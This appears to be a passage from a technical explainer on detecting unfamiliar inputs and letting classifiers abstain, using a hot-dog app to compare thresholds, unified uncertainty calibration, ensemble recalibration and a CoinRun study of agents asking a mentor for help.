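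Moving the threshold changes how many unfamiliar photos the detector catches and how many false alarms it raises. The table is based on the assumption that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar photos follow bell curves of equal width.

| Familiar photos accepted | Unfamiliar photos caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
| 95% | 4.0 | 50 | 7% |
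| 80% | 7.1 | 198 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% adds about 18 false alarms for each additional unfamiliar photo caught, and lowering it from 95% to 80% adds about 48. The 80% threshold is therefore worthwhile only if missing an unfamiliar photo is at least 48 times as bad as a false alarm, which might be true for medical scans but isn't for a novelty app like Not Hotdog.

The share of unfamiliar photos matters just as much. If 200 of the 1,000 photos were unfamiliar, the same detector at the 95% threshold would catch 80 and raise 40 false alarms, so two thirds of its warnings would be correct. Catching a photo prevents an error only if the label was wrong. If the detector catches four unfamiliar photos, as in the earlier example, and the app mislabels just one of them, users see about 54 warnings for each error prevented.

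*Know When to Abstain* (2025) scores an input by the ratio of its likelihood among wrongly classified inputs to its likelihood among correctly classified ones. This method doesn't need to distinguish unfamiliar photos from difficult familiar ones, but a developer still has to estimate the ratio for photos that users haven't sent yet.

### What to do with a flagged photo

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers of safety-critical systems plan how to respond to alerts before release, including the immediate action and the steps to fix the cause. Not Hotdog could immediately show "not sure" or ask the user what the photo shows. Answering would take the user a few seconds and give the developer a label for the photo.

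The best question for the app to ask depends on the type of uncertainty. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, suggest collecting more labelled examples if epistemic uncertainty dominates and measuring more about each example if aleatoric uncertainty dominates. A label would help with a strange sauce, and a second photo would help with the foil package. This advice assumes that the app can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, and the tests on trained networks give some reason to doubt that it can.

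A detector with many false alarms can still be good at choosing photos for people to label. In the example with 1,000 photos, 4 of the 54 flagged photos are unfamiliar, while a random 54 would include about 0.5 unfamiliar photos on average. Labelling the flagged photos therefore finds about seven times as many unfamiliar ones for the same amount of work.

But if every network is confident that a ketchup shoe is a hot dog, the detector never sends it for labelling. A developer should also label a random sample of users' photos and give users a way to report wrong answers. The reported ketchup shoes would provide the counterexamples that the training set lacked. Even a perfect detector wouldn't improve the app's labels unless the developer retrained the networks on these photos.

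### Unified uncertainty calibration

A hard threshold ignores how confident the classifier is. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, replace it with an extra logit for "unfamiliar" that competes with the logits of the known labels. Their method works with any score u(x) that rises for unfamiliar photos:

1. Compute u for a set of familiar validation photos and find the 95th percentile.
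2. Relabel the 5% of photos above it as "unfamiliar".
3. Fit a nonlinear function τ that turns u into a logit, by minimising the cross-entropy on the relabelled photos.
4. For a new photo, apply the softmax to the ordinary logits together with τ(u(x)).

The app declines to answer if the extra logit is the largest. The table uses invented values and assumes that the hard threshold corresponds to an extra logit of 2. The "not hotdog" logit is always 0.

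| Photo | "Hotdog" logit | Extra logit | Probability of "hotdog" | Probability of "unfamiliar" | Hard threshold | Unified calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dog with ketchup | 5 | −2 | 0.99 | 0.001 | Answers | Answers |
| Foil package | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | Answers | Declines |
| Shoe with ketchup | 4 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.27 | Declines | Answers "hotdog" |

The method helps with the foil package because it adds the photo's moderate unfamiliarity to the label's existing uncertainty. It hurts with the ketchup shoe because the app's misplaced confidence in the label outweighs a correct warning, although that confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.72. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz prove that the reduction in errors on unfamiliar photos equals the share of those photos that only their method rejects minus the share that only the hard threshold rejects. This difference could be negative for confident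 mistakes like the shoe.

They tested the method with four scores on an ImageNet classifier. The table gives the error rate with a hard threshold and, in brackets, the change in percentage points with unified calibration. An error means rejecting a familiar photo or accepting an unfamiliar one. ASH discards most of a network's feature values before computing the score.

| Score | Familiar test photos | NINCO | iNaturalist |
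|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 25.2% (+0.2) | 77.2% (−2.2) | 51.8% (−3.5) |
| ASH | 25.8% (0.0) | 67.6% (−1.4) | 15.9% (−0.2) |
| Mahalanobis | 34.1% (−0.5) | 30.8% (−0.4) | 16.5% (−2.2) |
| Nearest neighbours | 27.4% (−0.3) | 73.3% (−5.1) | 58.5% (−7.4) |

Unified calibration usually helped with unfamiliar photos, but the choice of score mattered far more. The Mahalanobis score's low error on NINCO is partly misleading, because its threshold evidently rejected many more familiar photos than intended. The score's error on familiar photos was 24.9% in the validation half and 34.1% in the test half. Unified calibration sometimes made results worse on familiar objects with a changed appearance. For example, it raised the nearest-neighbour version's error on artistic renditions by 0.7 points.

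Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that no calibration can recover a feature the network never learned. They ask whether a shape classifier should be uncertain about a known shape in an unseen colour. If it should, they suggest that general-purpose pretrained features may help.

Independent tests of unified calibration are hard to find, and later papers have combined the two kinds of uncertainty in other ways. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) use two hard thresholds, one for whether the photo is familiar and one for whether the label is trustworthy, and the app answers only if the photo passes both. Adding the familiarity score helped considerably with far-OOD images but only marginally with near-OOD ones. Their main measure is calculated with the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images, including the unfamiliar ones, so a developer should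 expect somewhat worse results.

Heiss and colleagues instead adjust the predictions of an ensemble with two constants:

adjusted logit of network m = ((1 − c₂) · average logit + c₂ · logit of network m) / c₁

The constant c₁ makes every network more or less confident, and c₂ increases or reduces their disagreement. Both come from familiar validation data. The five networks from earlier, with ketchup weights between 2 and 4, give the ketchup shoe logits of 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 7, and their average probability of "hotdog" is 0.93. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the logits become −5, −0.5, 4, 8.5 and 13, and the average probability falls to 0.67.

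This method reduced log loss on text classification by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods, and five adjusted networks could do better than 50 with ordinary temperature scaling. It doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes, because c₂ has no effect when the networks' logits are identical.

### Agents that ask for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested abstention in the game CoinRun. The researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin and let the agent ask a second, better-trained agent for its next move. Some versions of the agent asked for help when they were unsure which action to take. Others asked when a standard anomaly detector flagged the game's picture or the agent's internal features as unusual.

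All of them collected the coin more often than an agent without help. But for the same number of requests, asking for help at random times worked better than asking when unsure about the action, and about as well as the best anomaly detector. The agent that asked when unsure mostly did so after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. One used the game's picture, and it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used the agent's internal features, and it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. The agent apparently never learned to represent the coin, so a helper that relied on its features couldn't detect that the coin had moved.
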